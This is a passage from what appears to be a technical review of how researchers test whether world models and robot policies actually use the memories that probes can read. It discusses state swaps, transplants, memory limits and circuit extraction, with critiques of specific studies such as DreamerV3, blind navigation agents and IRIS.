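| DreamerV2 and the sparse-gating models | 35 steps | Actions and the model's own sampled codes |
| FloWM | 70 steps | Actions and the model's own rendered images |
| V-JEPA 2 | 14 time slots (3.5 seconds) | Real images of everything outside the hidden strip |

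The surroundings stay visible in V-JEPA 2's test, so it is not open loop. The predictor also estimates all the hidden slots together, so a later slot is further from the last sight of the ball but has not passed through more updates. The curve therefore doesn't show a state fading over repeated updates. When Xie and Alanwar also hid 90% of the surroundings, ViT-H's predictions favoured the ball's presence for longer, up to 1.1 seconds. This may be because the predictor otherwise fills the gap from neighbouring regions at the same moment. An RSSM in open loop cannot do this, because it receives no image.

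FloWM and the RSSMs are both recurrent, but FloWM's design specifies how a map should move when the agent turns, while an RSSM has to learn this. FloWM also renders a single expected image at each step, so it avoids the random switching that sampled codes can cause. A direct comparison of the two kinds of memory would require training both kinds of model on the same scenes, hiding the same objects for the same number of steps, and using probes of similar power.

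## Does the model use what a probe can read?

A probe could find 89% of the hidden blocks in FloWM's map, but FloWM may not use that information when it generates its next image. Interventions on the memory can test whether it does.

### Ways to change a memory

Suppose that a probe has found a direction $v$, of length 1, along which $h_t$ encodes the ball's side. The simplest edit removes what the state holds along that direction. A swap instead inserts the value from a donor $h^{d}$, a hidden state recorded in another episode:

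$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{removal:}\quad & h' = h - \big((h - \bar h)^\top v\big)\, v \\
\text{swap:}\quad & h' = h + \big((h^{d} - h)^\top v\big)\, v
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average state. Resetting the component to its average instead of zero keeps the edited state closer to real states. Swapping the component is more informative than removing it because we can predict a specific result, not just that something will change.

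One can also transplant the donor's entire state, or empty the state and rebuild it from only the last $k$ observations.

| Intervention | What a clear effect shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a direction | The model needs something along this direction | Whether it needs the remembered fact |
| Swap the value along a direction | This value can control what the model does | Whether it does so in normal operation |
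| Transplant the whole state | The state carries information that affects behaviour | Which part of the state carries it |
| Limit memory to $k$ steps | Behaviour depends on older observations | What the model remembers from them |

If an edit has no effect, the model may still use the information, because it may store a second copy elsewhere. In an RSSM, the obvious place for that copy is $z_t$, so a swap should cover both $h_t$ and $z_t$. Retraining the model to store more, as Pasukonis and colleagues did with object locations in the Memory Maze, changes the network as well as its state, so it doesn't test whether the original model used the information.

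### Edit now, measure later

While the agent faces the wall, the correct next image shows only the wall, regardless of where the ball is. Editing the ball's side in the hidden state should therefore not change the predicted image at first, even in a model that relies on this memory. Other edits change the next image, but their effect disappears one step later. The effect of an edit therefore has to be measured after a delay, when the correct image depends on the ball's side.

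For the ball, one would edit the state at step $t$ and run the model from both the edited and the original state, with the same actions and the same random numbers. At step $t+k$, when the agent has turned round, one compares the two predictions:

$$
E(k) = P\big(\text{ball on the right at } t+k \mid h'_t\big) - P\big(\text{ball on the right at } t+k \mid h_t\big)
$$

The actions must be fixed in advance. Otherwise an edit could make the agent turn the other way, and the difference at $t+k$ might come from what it saw after turning. The prediction also has to come from the prior, before the new image arrives and corrects the state. $E(k)$ should not depend on the probe that supplied $v$. This kind of dependence affected several of Aadithiyan's edits to DreamerV3.

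The usual control is a random edit of the same length. But when a state varies mostly along a few directions, a random edit points mostly along directions in which the state hardly varies, so it may do more damage than the edit being tested, or fade faster. A donor whose ball was on the same side is a closer comparison, because it changes the state in the same way without changing which side the ball was on.

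Even replacing a state with itself can appear to have an effect if the model samples its outputs. Liao and Cao (2026), in *Present but Not Remembered*, measured this in a robot policy whose actions are partly random. Swapping a state for itself changed the action by about 0.15 on their scale, and they subtract this amount from the effect of every real swap.

### Edits that create unnatural states

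A swap along one direction combines part of one real state with the rest of another, so the result may be unlike any state the model normally produces. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov et al., 2023) describes how this can make a model appear to use information that it ignores.

Two entries are enough for an example. The first entry stores the ball's side, +1 for right and −1 for left, but no later part of the model reads it. The second entry is always 0 in normal operation. If it weren't, the model would draw the ball on the right for positive values and on the left for negative ones. At 0 the model just guesses. Now take $v = (1, 1)/\sqrt 2$ and swap a "left" donor into a "right" state:

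$$
h' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \left[\begin{pmatrix} -2 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} v\right] v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}
$$

The ball moves to the left, as the donor's memory implies, and a linear probe along $v$ would also read the side perfectly. But the unedited model never uses its memory. The edit moved the ball by activating a dormant pathway.

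Transplanting the whole state gives $(-1, 0)$ and has no effect on the drawing. So if swapping along one direction has a larger effect than transplanting the whole state, that is a warning sign.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition, so a test based on it can reject good explanations. They also argue that Makelov and colleagues saw illusions in practice because of how they trained and evaluated their subspaces. Neither point removes the need to check each individual edit.

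*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) defends its swaps on two other grounds. First, its method looks for subspaces whose contents are nearly independent, so that values from different inputs combine freely. The example above would fail this requirement, because the state's components along $v$ and along the perpendicular direction $(1,-1)/\sqrt 2$ are always equal before the swap, and the swap makes them unequal. Second, the paper makes its edits at a bottleneck through which the model's information must pass, as Makelov and colleagues recommend. In an RSSM, everything from the past passes through $h_t$ and $z_t$, which makes $h_t$ a fairly good place to edit, although some of its directions may still be nearly dormant.

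Many trained recurrent networks pull unusual hidden states back towards typical ones, so an edit that produces an unusual state may disappear within a few steps even if the model uses the information. One can check whether an edited state is unusual by comparing its distance from the nearest real states with the usual distance between real states.

Replacing a memory with noise is an extreme case. *μVLA* (2026) studies a robot policy that carries 64 memory vectors from one step to the next. In the colour task, the robot sees a coloured cube for five steps and an empty table for the next five, then has to pick the matching cube out of several. Another task, TakeItBack, has a separate return phase.

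| Success rate | Colour task | TakeItBack |
|---|---|---|
| Normal memory | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Memory replaced by noise at every step | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Policy trained without memory | 0.09 | 0.87 |

The policy clearly uses its memory, as the paper concludes. But on TakeItBack the noise lowers performance by 78 points, while a policy that never had a memory performs only 12 points worse than the intact one. Most of the drop must therefore come from something other than losing information the task requires. The policy may have learned to get information from memory that it could have gotten from the image, or the noise may disrupt its other computations.

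Freezing the memory at its first value is a milder intervention than using noise, because that value is a real state from when the coloured cube was in view. With the memory frozen, success on the colour task fell to 0.36, well above the result with noise.

### The memory of a blind agent

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) limited one agent's memory and transplanted it into another. Their agents are policies, not world models. They were trained with rewards for approaching and reaching a goal, and were never trained to predict observations.

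An agent has to walk to a given point in a simulated house that it has never visited. It receives the goal's coordinates and its own position and heading relative to the start. It has no camera or touch sensor, so it can detect a wall only when a step forward does not move it as expected. Its memory is an LSTM whose state has 3,072 entries.

The agent reached the goal in 95.1% of episodes, and its path efficiency averaged 62.9%. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the agent's route, or zero if the agent fails to reach the goal.

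To test how far back the agent's memory reaches, Wijmans and colleagues rebuilt its state at every step from only the last $k$ observations. With $k = 1$ the agent almost always failed. Performance kept improving until $k$ reached about 1,000 steps, in which an agent walks 89 metres on average. This is good evidence that the agent uses its memory, but the 1,000-step figure is less certain. The agent had never trained with a state rebuilt from scratch in the middle of a route, and Wijmans and colleagues acknowledge that some of the drop in performance may come from unfamiliar states.

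They therefore also trained agents with a fixed memory limit from the start. These agents did better than those whose memory was cut only during the test, but even with a limit of 256 steps, the longest that was practical to train, they did not match agents with unlimited memory. This supports the claim that the agent uses information more than 256 steps old, although the limits also made training harder in other ways.

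### Giving one agent's memory to another

In the transplant experiment, a first agent walked from a start to a goal. A second agent then began at the same start, with the first agent's final LSTM state as its initial memory. The second agent's path efficiency was 85.0%, compared with 62.9% for the first.

That comparison overstates what the memory contributed, because Wijmans and colleagues tested the second agent only on episodes in which the first had succeeded. Just excluding the failures raises the first agent's efficiency to about 66%. The study's two controls provide a fairer comparison. One second agent received an empty state, and another received a state from an untrained network led along the same path. Both were about 13 points less efficient than the agent with the trained memory.

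The transplanted memory was equally useful for walking back from the goal to the start. The second agent also skipped the first agent's detours and cut through space that the first had not crossed. When the first agent had taken an inefficient route, points on the second agent's path were on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, or 0.55 metres on the return journey. In a version with no sensor input, a second agent could often complete trips of up to five metres from memory.

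However, the second agent had its own network, trained on thousands of such memories, so, like a probe, it could learn to read whatever they contained. Its success shows that the state holds information useful for navigation, but not that the first agent used it. The memory limit is better evidence that the first agent used this information.

Wijmans and colleagues also decoded floor plans from the final state, for areas within 2.5 metres of the agent's path. The overlap between the predicted and true free space, divided by their combined area, averaged 32.5% with a trained agent's memory and 12.5% with an untrained one's. The decoder had learned typical house layouts. When the agent had followed one wall, for instance, the decoder often filled in a parallel wall to make a corridor.

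The results were mixed in agents with a depth camera, which can see the walls and so have less reason to remember them. The untrained memory gave slightly better maps by the same measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but the trained memory did better when free and blocked cells counted equally (61.8% against 53.1%).

The claim that the blind agent selectively forgets detours is weaker. Decoders for its past positions made larger errors on detours than on the rest of the route. But if the agent's hidden state held only a vague memory of the route, a decoder could predict positions between the start and the present location, and its errors would also be largest on detours. The control used states from unrelated episodes, so it doesn't rule this out. A no-memory baseline that received the agent's current position would help to do so.

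### Memory circuits in DreamerV3

Another approach switches off parts of the network instead of changing the states directly. A circuit is a subset of the weights that can perform a task without the others. *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3* (Sobotka, 2025), a NeurIPS workshop paper, reports circuits that keep full task performance with as little as 0.16% of DreamerV3's parameters, which would be 320,000 at the model's default size of 200 million. Using these circuits to guide changes to the weights altered the agent's behaviour as intended in 90% of cases on average.

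The abstract gives these figures without naming the tasks or the controls, and both affect how to interpret them. A tiny circuit would be unsurprising if the task requires the agent to remember one bit, but remarkable if it requires a map.

The extraction method finds the circuit by optimising a mask that specifies which weights to keep. *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) argues that, unlike probes, such masks test directly whether a model uses its representations. But optimising a mask is itself a form of learning, so it may find a circuit that can do the task but is not the one the model normally uses. Sobotka found that circuits could also improve undertrained models when applied to them as masks, which suggests caution because the mask then supplied something the weights had not yet learned.

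The minimum control is a comparison with random circuits of the same size. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) creates these by shuffling each learned mask within its part of a vision transformer, which keeps the number of active units in each part the same. Optimising a mask on an untrained DreamerV3 would be a stricter test, because it would show how much the search can achieve without any learned memory.

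*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) reports a fuller check on a recurrent model that solves reasoning problems over several internal steps. The circuit it tests keeps eight of the model's twenty recurrent components. On problems not used to choose those eight, the circuit gave the same answer as the full model 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for a random set of eight and 52.7% for the other twelve.

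The study then transplanted internal states between problems in both the full model and the circuit. In each, the effect depended on the step at which the transplant took place, and the largest increase was similar (69.9% in the full model and 63.9% in the circuit). This agreement is better evidence than task performance alone, because a circuit that solved the problems differently would probably respond differently to the transplants.

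The 90% editing success in DreamerV3 means that changing these weights can change the agent's behaviour, which would be useful for correcting a trained agent. An edit would show that the weights hold a particular memory only if it also left the agent's other memories intact.

### Shifting a state along a probe's direction

In *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, Zhang (2026) used both probes and edits to study two non-recurrent world models of the Atari games Breakout and Pong. IRIS turns each image into 16 discrete codes and predicts the next codes with a transformer. DIAMOND generates the next image by gradually removing noise. Linear probes for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout reached an $R^2$ of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND.

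Zhang then shifted the hidden states in the fifth layer of IRIS by an amount $\alpha$ along each probe's weight direction and measured the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the shift. The size of the shift and the KL divergence had a correlation of at least 0.96 for every property, which Zhang takes as confirmation that IRIS uses these representations. Zhang reports no such edits for DIAMOND.

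Almost any direction would pass this test. For small shifts along a direction $w$ of length 1, the KL divergence is approximately

$$
\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\, \alpha^2\, w^\top F\, w
$$

where $F$ is the Fisher information of the prediction with respect to the hidden state. The change grows with the square of the shift along every direction to which the prediction is at all sensitive. If the values of $|\alpha|$ are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, their correlation with $\alpha^2$ is about 0.97, almost exactly what Zhang found. The correlation therefore reveals little about the ball or the paddle.

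The size of the effect would be more informative if Zhang also reported the effect of edits along random directions. At $\alpha = 40$ the divergence was 0.033 for the paddle's position and 0.002 for the ball's. Replacing the code for the part of the image with the score and bricks produced a divergence above 1. A KL divergence also does not show whether the predicted ball moved in the intended direction, which we would need to know to claim that the model uses this information. Zhang describes the edit as coarse and suggests more targeted methods.

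### Readable information that has little effect

Liao and Cao's audit tests whether robot policies use the past observations they receive. Its main subject, Octo-Small, isn't recurrent and receives only the previous and current camera images. A linear probe on the activations for the previous image recovered some of the earlier scene, with an $R^2$ of up to 0.398. When the probe had to predict only the part of the earlier scene that could not be predicted from the current image, the highest $R^2$ in 81 versions of the test was 0.019.

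Liao and Cao conclude that the stored past is a redundant copy of the present, which is plausible because successive images from a robot's camera differ very little. However, their conclusion applies only to what linear probes could read, since the first probe left about 60% of the variance in the earlier scene unexplained.

Their interventions don't depend on the probe. They replaced the activations for the previous image with a donor's and compared the effect on the action when the current image was intact and when it was black. Blacking out the current image increased the effect by 0.043 in the fourth layer (95% interval 0.016 to 0.069). Blurring it or covering part of it made no significant difference. From the sixth layer on, the increase disappeared, although the probe could still read the earlier scene there. Blocking the network's access to the earlier image gave the same cutoff.

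Octo-Small thus seems to use the past only when the current image provides no information. But a completely black image is an unusual input and may not represent ordinary gaps in vision. CronusVLA, the second design tested, instead relied on the past more when the current image was clear than when it was black. Inserting another episode's past moved CronusVLA's action towards that episode's action, whereas supplying the past again in Octo-Small did not repair its action. The probes found almost no separate information about the past in either policy, so their scores could not have predicted this difference.

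Information can also be readable and relevant but poorly arranged for the part of the system that needs it. Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models*, trained variants of LeWM, the non-recurrent model that plans by distance to a goal state. One variant also learned to infer the action that leads from one state to the next. Another, DA-LeWM, learned to infer both that action and the one a demonstrator took on the way to a goal.

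Four model variants, including one with further training objectives, differed by at most 0.03 in $R^2$ on probes for the state, the action and the action towards the goal, but their success on a block-pushing task differed by up to 43 points.

| | Rank correlation between predicted and real cost | Success |
|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| LeWM, also inferring actions | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.412 | 92.7% |

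For the rank correlation, Wang and colleagues drew 64 random plans for each of 30 start-goal pairs. They ranked the plans twice, once by the model's distance to the goal and once by the true distance after running each plan in the simulator.

As with distances between DreamerV1's states, the cause may be that a distance weights all directions equally, while a probe can correct for stretched directions. Suppose the model predicts perfectly, but its distances are 1 to 3 times the true ones, depending on direction. A plan that ends 1 unit from the goal could appear to end 3 units away, while one that ends 2 units away could appear to end 2 units away. The planner would then choose the second plan, which is worse, although a linear probe could recover both end positions exactly.

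The rank correlation explains only part of the results. Both the correlation and the success rate rose with the first extra objective. But the correlation was slightly lower for DA-LeWM than for the variant that only inferred actions, even though DA-LeWM succeeded 29 points more often. Random plans may be the wrong sample for explaining that gap, because the planner makes its final choice among plans that are all fairly good.
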